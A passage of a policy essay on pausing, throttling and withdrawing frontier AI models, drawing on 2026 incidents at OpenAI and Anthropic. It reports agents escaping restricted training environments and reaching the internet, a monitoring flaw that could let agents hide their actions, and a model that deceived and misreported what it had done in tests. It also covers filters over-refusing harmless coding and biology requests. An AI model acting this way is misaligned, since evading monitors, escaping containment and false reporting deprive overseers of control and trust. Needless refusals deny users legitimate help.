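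After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored code execution fairly quickly in a more secure form, then reviewed the jobs one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026.

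OpenAI wrote there that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't say how much they cost. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If that work cost $50 million to run, monitoring would add roughly $10 million.

Customers barely noticed OpenAI's slowdown. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that product work, most deployment and most research continued. It quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) made a similar point about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to list their shares. Anthropic had just said that its most capable models needed no pause if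 it followed certain safeguards. An authority could remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down by setting the same conditions for every developer.

A second pause followed on 20 September, when an agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

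OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. Some got out and reached the internet through flaws the company hadn't known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. In a review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other vulnerabilities in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*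 (2026). An authority that imposes a hold would need someone independent to check the repairs before lifting it.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and continued tasks without asking permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI said Astra was not the model involved in the September incident.

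OpenAI kept some of what it had invested. It planned to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Compared with an October launch, OpenAI probably lost between two and seven weeks of sales of the better model, minus whatever customers spent on the existing one. Some businesses waited longer for an improvement, but none had to rebuild anything.

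Delaying a model's release doesn't protect outsiders while it is still being tested, as the Hugging Face case showed. Protecting them requires pausing the tests or strengthening the barriers around them. Neither measure helps with flaws discovered only after launch, as happened with Fable 5.

### Throttling Fable 5 after its return

Fable 5 was more restricted when it came back on 1 July than when it went offline in June. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks over 99 percent of attempts to use the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, users receive a notice and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

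Before the June order, Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a technique that gets slightly past the filter is still unlikely to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

Customers with harmless requests bear most of the burden. In an invented example, a classifier checks a million coding requests a day, of which 100 use the dangerous technique. If it catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it flags 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A programmer whose request is wrongly flagged may only get a weaker answer, but people who defend computer systems will probably be flagged more often because their questions resemble an attacker's.

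Anthropic paid to build the classifier and may lose some annoyed customers, but most still pay for the service. An authority could shift more of the cost to the developer by making it publish the classifier's false alarm rate and discount requests that the classifier wrongly sends to a weaker model.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reported complaints within days that Fable 5 restricted coding more than before and refused basic questions about biology. Anthropic promised to get better at telling legitimate coding requests from misuse. In August, after consulting experts inside and outside the company, it retrained the separate biology filter. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the filter now blocks far fewer harmless requests than at launch. A developer can thus reduce the burden a throttle puts on outsiders while the restriction is still in force.

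Throttling alone may cost the developer too little to deter it. Suppose throttling cost the developer 15 and outsiders 20, had a 0.9 chance of being imposed, and passed 5 percent of the outsiders' cost on to the developer. The pressure on the developer would be only 14.4. Adding a fine of 68 would raise it just above the required 75.

### Anthropic's promises to the government

When the government lifted the order, Anthropic promised early testing and reporting. It also promised to let officials test the safeguards as well as the models, and to assign staff to help them. It will set up teams for joint security research, provide computing power for government tests, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

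These promises could make future models safer, but they don't prove that the order deterred anything, because Anthropic made them only after it had lost its best model and wanted it back.

Some of this work had started before the order. Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. The order may have led Anthropic to do more, but nobody knows what it would have promised without it.

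Other developers' behaviour would be better evidence, but it is mixed. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in stages at the government's request while the order was in force, but its agents broke into Hugging Face the following month. The intrusion doesn't show that deterrence failed, because OpenAI had only weeks to respond and the order was about customers getting around safeguards, not agents escaping from tests.

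### Notice, continued access and compensation

Developers already promise notice before retiring a model, usually 60 days at Anthropic and six months for OpenAI's main API models. But a company can change these promises. In August 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. When OpenAI did remove it, users got 15 days' notice. A regulator or a contract could make a minimum notice period binding, with an exception for urgent danger.

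Businesses have generally had better protection than individuals. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed all the older models from ChatGPT at once but left them in the API, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets administrators of business and university accounts keep some older models for a limited time. The page lists GPT-4o as both retired and available, so customers should check their own accounts before relying on the model.

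An authority could ask for the same arrangement for dependent users. The developer would close the model to new customers, so that no more people become dependent on it, and keep it running for existing ones, so that they can leave gradually. This suits a model whose main fault is that it is outdated or easily misused by strangers, but it is a poor remedy for one that harms the people attached to it, as lawsuits allege GPT-4o did.

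Preserving a model is a more limited remedy. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Users can't talk to stored weights, but a developer that still has them can restore the model if a court overturns its ban or an investigation clears it.

Compensation helps businesses more than it helps dependent users, few of whom asked OpenAI for money. The company in the earlier example lost $115,000 after a sudden shutdown, so it would receive $57,500 if the developer had to pay half. Compensation would require a law that overrides contract terms like Anthropic's, which exclude liability for suspensions.

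Such a law would also have to handle claims as broad as Legion's. A court would want evidence of loss, such as cancelled orders or overtime bills. A fixed payment for each day offline would be easier to administer, though it would overpay some customers and underpay others. If customers could recover their whole loss, they would have less reason to keep a second supplier. Paying half the loss would leave them some incentive to prepare.

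It is harder to decide who should pay when the authority was wrong. If the danger was as minor as Anthropic claimed in June, making Anthropic compensate its customers would have punished it for the government's mistake. The law could require the developer to pay only if it is later found at fault, but customers would then wait longer for their money.

Developers sometimes make up for lost access without being told to. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that Anthropic extended subscribers' access to Fable 5 until 12 July. Counting partial days, subscribers had the model at no extra charge for about sixteen days, slightly more than the two weeks Anthropic first offered.

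### When there is no time for notice

The model keeps running during a notice period, so notice makes sense only if it prevents more harm than the model does in that time. In the example, notice saves outsiders 150 units. With a 60-day notice period, the authority should take the model offline at once if it does more than 2.5 units of harm a day. Announcing the reason for a withdrawal can also increase the daily harm, because attackers learn what to look for and how long they have.

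Throttling the dangerous capability immediately may reduce the harm enough to allow a notice period before the rest of the model is withdrawn. That won't work if the danger affects everything the model does, or if no filter reliably blocks it. An immediate ban is then safer, particularly when the harm would be severe and permanent.

Anthropic has proposed four tests for judging how serious a way around a model's safeguards is:

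1. How much does it let an attacker do that other available tools don't?
2. For how many kinds of attack does it work?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily can someone find out about it?

High scores on all four tests would strongly support acting the same day. According to Anthropic, the bypass that led to the June order would score low on the first, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. But Anthropic wrote the tests after a government had shut down its best model, and the companies helping to draft the final version, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell AI. An authority could still use the tests without letting a developer do the scoring.

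Even if officials don't know the answers in the first few hours, they can suspend the model for a few days and set a date by which they must publish their evidence or let the model return. A short order limits the damage if they are wrong. If they also state what the developer has to fix, lifting the order after the repair won't look like backing down.

The authority can also exempt some users, such as hospitals or people defending critical infrastructure, if the danger comes from strangers misusing the model rather than from the model itself. Fines and compensation can wait until after the emergency, when the authority knows more about who was at fault and what customers lost.
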